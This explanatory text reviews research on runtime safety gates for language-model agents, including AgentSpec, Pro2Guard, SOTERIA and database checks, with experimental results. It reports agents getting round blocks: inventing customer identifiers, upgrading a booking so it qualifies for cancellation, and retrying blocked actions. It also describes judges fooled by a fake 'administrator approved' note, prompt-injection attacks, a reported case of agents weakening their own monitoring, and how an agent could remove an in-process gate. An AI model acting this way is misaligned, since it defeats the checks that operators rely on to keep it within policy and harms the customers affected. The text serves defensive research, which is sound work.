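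If the engineer has a finite model of how the agent responds to blocks, an algorithm can compute the best gate. In one two-step model with a 5% risk limit, a gate that used the history of the whole episode had an expected loss of 0.551. The expected loss was 0.863 for the best gate that used only the current score and step number, and 1.137 for the best gate with a single fixed threshold.

### Guardrails learned from text

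A judge that examines only the proposed action may detect a danger too late. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues train a network to predict whether an action will lead to a failure the agent cannot avoid. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that reads a text description of the situation. It estimates the worst future safety margin from its *latent state*, the internal numerical representation of that text, and proposes a safer action when the estimate falls too low. Training uses the discounted safety equation described earlier, with margins such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget.

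In a simulated driving task, ReGuard received only text, such as the distance and direction of each obstacle. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A comparison guardrail with access to the true state succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%.

ReGuard often overestimated its ability to recover. It flagged as unsafe only 56% of the proposed actions after which its own recovery attempts would fail. Discounting produces this kind of error, though the experiment does not show how much it contributed. The method also treats each latent state as a single real state, just as the first cart shield treated its sensor readings as correct. Pandya and colleagues note that one latent state may correspond to several real ones, and that a robust version would require all of them to be safe.

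They also trained a conventional classifier to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. It had the lowest failure rate when it protected other driving agents, but only because each alarm ended the simulation before the car could crash, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Pairing the classifier with a separate recovery policy barely improved the success rate, because its alarms often came too late for the car to recover.

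In a shopping task, the guardrail could remove at most five items from a basket before checkout and had to keep the total within $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting baskets, while the unmodified small models succeeded with four or five.

In another test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver. The researchers gave it the correct steering action, so it only had to phrase the advice persuasively. Its interventions reduced the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4% with a cooperative driver, and from 67.8% to 57.1% with a driver who responded only to advice that seemed urgent.

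ReGuard learns from outcomes, so it can work where nobody can write down a state space, but it needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions end in harm. Each guardrail is also trained for one fixed safety rule, so a new rule requires new training.

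## How well do runtime gates work on language-model agents?

When a program can check a rule exactly, a gate can stop every tool call that breaks it. The agent may still fail at its task, or complete it only because the gate stopped a mistake. A gate cut task success by more than a quarter in one experiment, and gates raised it by about two fifths in another.

### Rules that intercept tool calls

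*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language for writing rules about an agent's actions. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response if they all hold. For example, before any bank transfer, a rule can check whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, ask the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a preset action or ask the language model to reconsider. The last response gives the weakest protection because it relies on the model's own judgement.

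AgentSpec evaluates its rules' conditions with ordinary code, so the same action in the same situation always gets the same verdict. But that code may only approximate the property a rule is meant to check. Code can check a list to determine whether someone belongs to the user's family, but AgentSpec's rules judge whether a Python program is dangerous by looking for suspicious patterns in its text.

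Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for a benchmark of 750 risky requests to a coding agent. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 (79%). In two categories the rules flagged none of the 58 programs, because the agent's code didn't contain the flaw the request described. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91%, which fits the paper's headline figure of over 90%. When the researchers inspected the flagged programs, they judged 58 of them harmless.

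The researchers also tested a household robot in simulation. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, depending on the category of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole task. The researchers based the rules on the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, so these results apply to hazards that somebody has anticipated.

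### Estimating the risk of a later violation

A rule about the next action may intervene later than an engineer would like. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *PRO2GUARD*, instead estimate the chance that an agent will eventually reach an unsafe state. Their monitor works as follows:

1. It records many runs of the agent.
2. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on".
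3. It counts how often each combination of facts follows each other one, which gives a *Markov chain*, a model where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.
4. At runtime, it uses the chain to calculate the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, and intervenes if this exceeds a threshold.

In one example, the risk that the agent will run the microwave with a fork inside is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is in. Pro2Guard acts on what the agent will probably do, so with a threshold of 5% it intervenes as soon as the agent puts the fork in. A maximally permissive shield would block only the action that switches the microwave on, because until then the agent can still take the fork out. Early intervention is more useful for a car, where blocking the last action before a crash would not prevent it.

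People choose the unsafe states, the facts and the threshold, and the probabilities come from recorded runs. The calculation is exact for the learned chain, but the chain is an estimate. The chain's statistical guarantee depends on those runs being independent samples of the tasks and surroundings the agent will meet. The agent may behave differently after an update or an intervention.

In household tasks, the monitor intervened in 93.6% of unsafe tasks when its threshold was 10%, but the agent completed only 17.5% of tasks when each intervention stopped it. With a different threshold, and with interventions that prompted the agent to reconsider instead of stopping it, the monitor enforced safety in 65.4% of unsafe tasks and the agent completed 80.4% of tasks. In driving scenarios, the monitor used a threshold of 30% and predicted every traffic violation and collision 0.8 to 38.7 seconds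 ahead. Each decision took 5 to 30 milliseconds.

### Verifying a plan before the first tool call

An agent that meets a block halfway through a task may have no permitted way to finish. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, reduce this risk by having the language model write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a small program that lists the steps, the conditions for each branch and the possible endings. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then checks that

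- every tool call meets the tool's stated requirements;
- the plan cannot get stuck between steps;
- every path through the plan obeys the rules.

Suppose an airline lets an agent cancel a booking made within the last 24 hours, but only after checking that the customer hasn't flown part of the trip. The verifier rejects a plan that looks up the booking, checks its age and cancels it, because no step checks for flights already taken. It reports the broken rule, and the model tries again, up to eight times.

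The agent may depart from a verified plan, so SOTERIA also has a gate. Before each tool call, the gate adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and blocks the call if the resulting record would break a rule. The remaining steps of the plan then show the agent how it might continue. If no plan passes every check, the agent works from the best partly verified plan, and the gate still applies all the rules.

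SOTERIA's checks don't estimate probabilities, but its plan verification assumes that the tool descriptions are accurate. A language model drafts these descriptions and the rules from company policy documents, and people correct the drafts. The process took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 rules in total.

Two of the benchmarks, one of 50 airline tasks and one of 114 retail tasks, came from τ²-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The third consisted of 43 longer tasks from Toolathlon that involved files, documents and terminals. Each of four language models attempted every task once. The table gives the airline results. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the share of tasks completed and the second is the share completed without breaking a rule.

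| Model | No gate | AgentSpec | SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48%, 34% | 60%, 50% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52%, 28% | 50%, 36% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58%, 30% | 56%, 26% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64%, 52% | 62%, 56% | 88% |

Agents using SOTERIA broke no rules in any of the three benchmarks. The gate and the scoring used the same written rules, which makes this result less surprising. The gate was still essential, because with verified plans alone the airline agents broke rules 12 times with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 times with Gemini 3 Flash. Agents using AgentSpec broke some rules even though He and colleagues had translated the same rules into its language, so the translation probably lost part of the rules' content.

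The improvement in task success is less certain. In five further runs of the airline tasks, with a limit of three planning retries, GPT-5.4-mini completed an average of 50.8% of tasks without a violation using SOTERIA and 48.0% using AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlapped. With no gate, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With SOTERIA it completed fewer tasks overall, 18.6%, but all of them without breaking a rule.

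The gate's checks take negligible time, but planning costs money. SOTERIA writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which raised the cost of an airline task from 3 to 13 cents with GPT-5.4-mini and from 32 to 80 cents with Claude Opus 4.6. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan each, and SOTERIA made them cheaper than using no gate with all four models, because the agents wasted fewer steps.

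One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The verifier can confirm that every successful path in the plan includes this step, but no gate can make the agent take it. Observing no violations of such a rule therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will always follow it.

### Why one gate lowered task success and another raised it

Ray tested gates that use a small language model as the judge. A 7-billion-parameter agent ran 949 episodes of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text returned by a tool may contain an attacker's instructions. Ray then repeated all the episodes with each of two gates.

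| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Strict, with a 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| Lighter, with a 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The strict gate stopped most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The lighter gate hardly affected task success, but its reduction in attacks was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lighter gate and 22 succeeded only with it. A block can lead the agent to take different actions, and another attack can then succeed, although some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

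Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found the opposite effect on task success in *Reason Less, Verify More*. They used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, where the booking tools carry out any properly formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state with no error message. They added four gates, each a short program that checks a proposed change against the database and rejects it if it breaks a particular rule.

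The gates raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0%, with 250 trials in each condition. A second set of 750 trials per condition gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent would complete in all five trials rose from 8% to 26%. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that experiment, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

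The two experiments differ in what a violation does to the task. If an airline agent cancels a booking it should have kept, the final database is wrong and the task has failed. Blocking the cancellation removes the cause of the failure, and the gate's explanation gives the agent a chance to correct itself. In AgentDojo, an agent can carry out an attacker's instruction and still complete the user's task, so blocking the attack doesn't necessarily help the agent complete that task. Blocking harmless calls interferes with the task, and a gate that blocks 78% of all calls blocks many of these. The airline gates could also look up the facts they needed, while Ray's judges had to interpret text.

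Reddy and colleagues found no benefit from gates where the tools already enforced the rules. Success on eight retail tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates. The drop could be due to chance, and they attribute it largely to a bug in one gate. They wrote and tested the airline gates on the same 50 tasks, so the airline improvement might be smaller on new ones. Part of that improvement may also come from the explanations given with each block, which they did not test separately.

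### Safe actions without safe tasks

A gate can block nearly every unsafe action and still leave few tasks completed safely. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) give this warning in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, citing *The Verifier Tax* (2026). *The Verifier Tax* separates safe successes, unsafe successes and failures on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. According to the survey, the gate blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. After a block, agents invented customer identifiers to get past authentication or found other unsafe routes. Checking also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

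The 5% figure isn't a general limit. It comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest certainty rating. In the SOTERIA experiments, agents with AgentSpec completed between 26% and 56% of airline tasks without a violation. Those experiments used different agents, rules and tasks, so they don't refute the 5% result.

*PRO2GUARD* reports that its monitor enforced safety in 65.37% of unsafe tasks. The survey describes this result as a 65.37% reduction in unsafe actions, which is a different quantity.

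Some agents get stuck when they are blocked. In one of the airline tasks, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly hit the same gate and failed all five trials because it never found a plan that the policy allowed. Offering a permitted action can help. Dantas and colleagues report that Agent-C, which makes the model generate a compliant tool call in place of a forbidden one, raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

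### When the facts change after the check

A gate may approve an action that becomes unsafe before it takes effect. Suppose an agent reads that a dataset has passed validation and decides to publish it. If another program marks the data as invalid after the gate's check but before publication, the agent publishes bad data. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error.

A database can prevent it by performing the check and the action as one operation. But the engineer must choose what to check, because most changes to the data are harmless. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several choices using 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a job or granting access. In the tests, another program changed the data at the worst possible moment. Each gate faced 3,520 attempts, of which 1,600 involved a harmful change and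 1,600 a harmless one.

| Gate | Unsafe changes, share of all attempts | Blocks after a harmless change | Safe completions, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks first and writes separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Blocks if anything in the database has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Blocks if the record has a new version number | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Rechecks the safety conditions while writing | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

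The last gate's safe completions include cases where the other program had already produced the intended result.

Checking separately failed in every harmful case because the experiment forced the data to change between the check and the action. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe because that gap was so short. With no check, up to 66% of attempts were unsafe under heavy traffic, because the data could change while the agent was still generating its response.

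Rechecking works only for conditions that somebody has written down. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions did not mention, and the gate let all five through. In one, an agent deletes a file just after another job has started to depend on it. Adding "no other job uses this file" to the check was not enough, because the database could evaluate it before the other job's entry became visible. The deletion was safe in all 100 overlapping trials only when both programs had to lock the file's record first. Locking raised the typical deletion time from 2.1 to 2.3 milliseconds.

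The message that accompanies a block also affects whether the agent tries again. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,839 blocks after which retrying was never safe. The agent retried 48.2% of the time when the message reported only a version change and the agent saw a possibly outdated copy of the data. Showing it the current data reduced this to 26.6%. Also explaining that a safety condition had failed reduced the rate to 5.2%, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6%. The gate can block these retries too, but a more informative message makes the agent less likely to waste attempts.

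### Does every effect pass through the gate?

The guarantee covers only effects that the gate can intercept. Intercepting every effect, which security engineers call *complete mediation*, is easiest when each tool does one narrow thing, such as cancelling a reservation. A tool that runs arbitrary code is harder to control. An AgentSpec rule that searches a program for the file-deletion command `rm` will miss deletions made with Python's `os.remove`. One of SOTERIA's rules bans `rm -rf`, but a script could delete the same files another way. To prevent this, the gate has to intercept the deletion itself, as Tether does.

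A gate that crashes can also let an unsafe call through. Reddy and colleagues designed their gates to allow a call if the gate's own code fails, so that a bug would not block harmless work. For a payment or a deletion, it may be better to block the call until someone fixes the bug.

### Do the rules say what was meant?

A language model can write a rule that is syntactically valid but means the wrong thing. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. 96.1% of the translations were syntactically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models may do better, but a rule's validity is still poor evidence that it is correct.

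Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules. For the household robot, 95.6% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. One rule banned all pouring, including watering plants. Another, meant to keep unsuitable objects off a hot stove, missed a kettle of wine. The driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. One failure came from a speed limit for fog and rain that applied only in the fast lane.

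People also make mistakes when they write gates. Reddy and colleagues checked each blocked action against the correct solution to the task. Their cancellation gate was right all 161 times, but their baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. They credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement in task success. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only two percentage points. Removing any one of the other four raised success by three to six points.

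He and colleagues corrected several of SOTERIA's rules while auditing the results. Even a careful audit can leave disagreement about what a policy means. In one airline task, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. An agent without a gate upgraded one to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. τ²-bench gave the agent full credit, but He and colleagues consider the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit. Their two written rules on cancellation would not prevent it, because an agent could satisfy both by looking up the reservation again after the upgrade and checking that the customer hadn't flown.

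### Can the agent alter the gate?

An agent can get past a gate without touching its code if it supplies the information the gate relies on. Zheng and colleagues tested a version check that took the expected version number from the agent's own request. The small models in the test sometimes wrote the wrong number, and the check still passed if another program's change happened to bring the record to that number. With this check, 4.9% of attempts were unsafe, compared with none when the gate used the number it had recorded itself.

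Text can have the same effect on a judge. Ray added a 16-token note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the note raised the miss rate for violations by 20 to 60 percentage points in eight of the 11 judges tested.

The agent may also be able to change the gate directly. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

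AgentSpec intercepts a function in LangChain, the software that runs the agent. If the agent can execute code in the same process or edit LangChain's files, it may be able to remove the check. An engineer can prevent this by running the gate as a separate service, under an account that the agent cannot use, and giving only that service the database password. This also provides complete mediation for the database, because the agent can change records only through the gate.
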